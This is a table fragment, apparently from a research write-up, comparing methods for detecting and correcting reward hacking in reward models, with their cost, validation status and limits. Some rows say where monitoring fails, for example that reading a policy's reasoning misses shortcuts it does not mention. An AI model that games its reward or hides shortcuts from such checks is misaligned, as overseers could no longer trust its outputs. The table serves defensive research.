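| Autoencoder features (SteerRM) | Moderate, if a suitable autoencoder exists | Yes, as tested | Covered only the early layers; left much of the style gap in place |
| Direction of updates | Moderate, with a clean run for comparison | No | Tested on one known loophole, after hacking was widespread; new skills might look the same |
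| Reading the reasoning | Low to moderate | No | Misses shortcuts the policy doesn't mention, especially if training puts pressure on the reasoning |
| Retraining with a length correction | High | Yes | Can move reliance to another feature |
| Tracking several features after a fix | High | Yes | Says nothing about features that aren't on the list |
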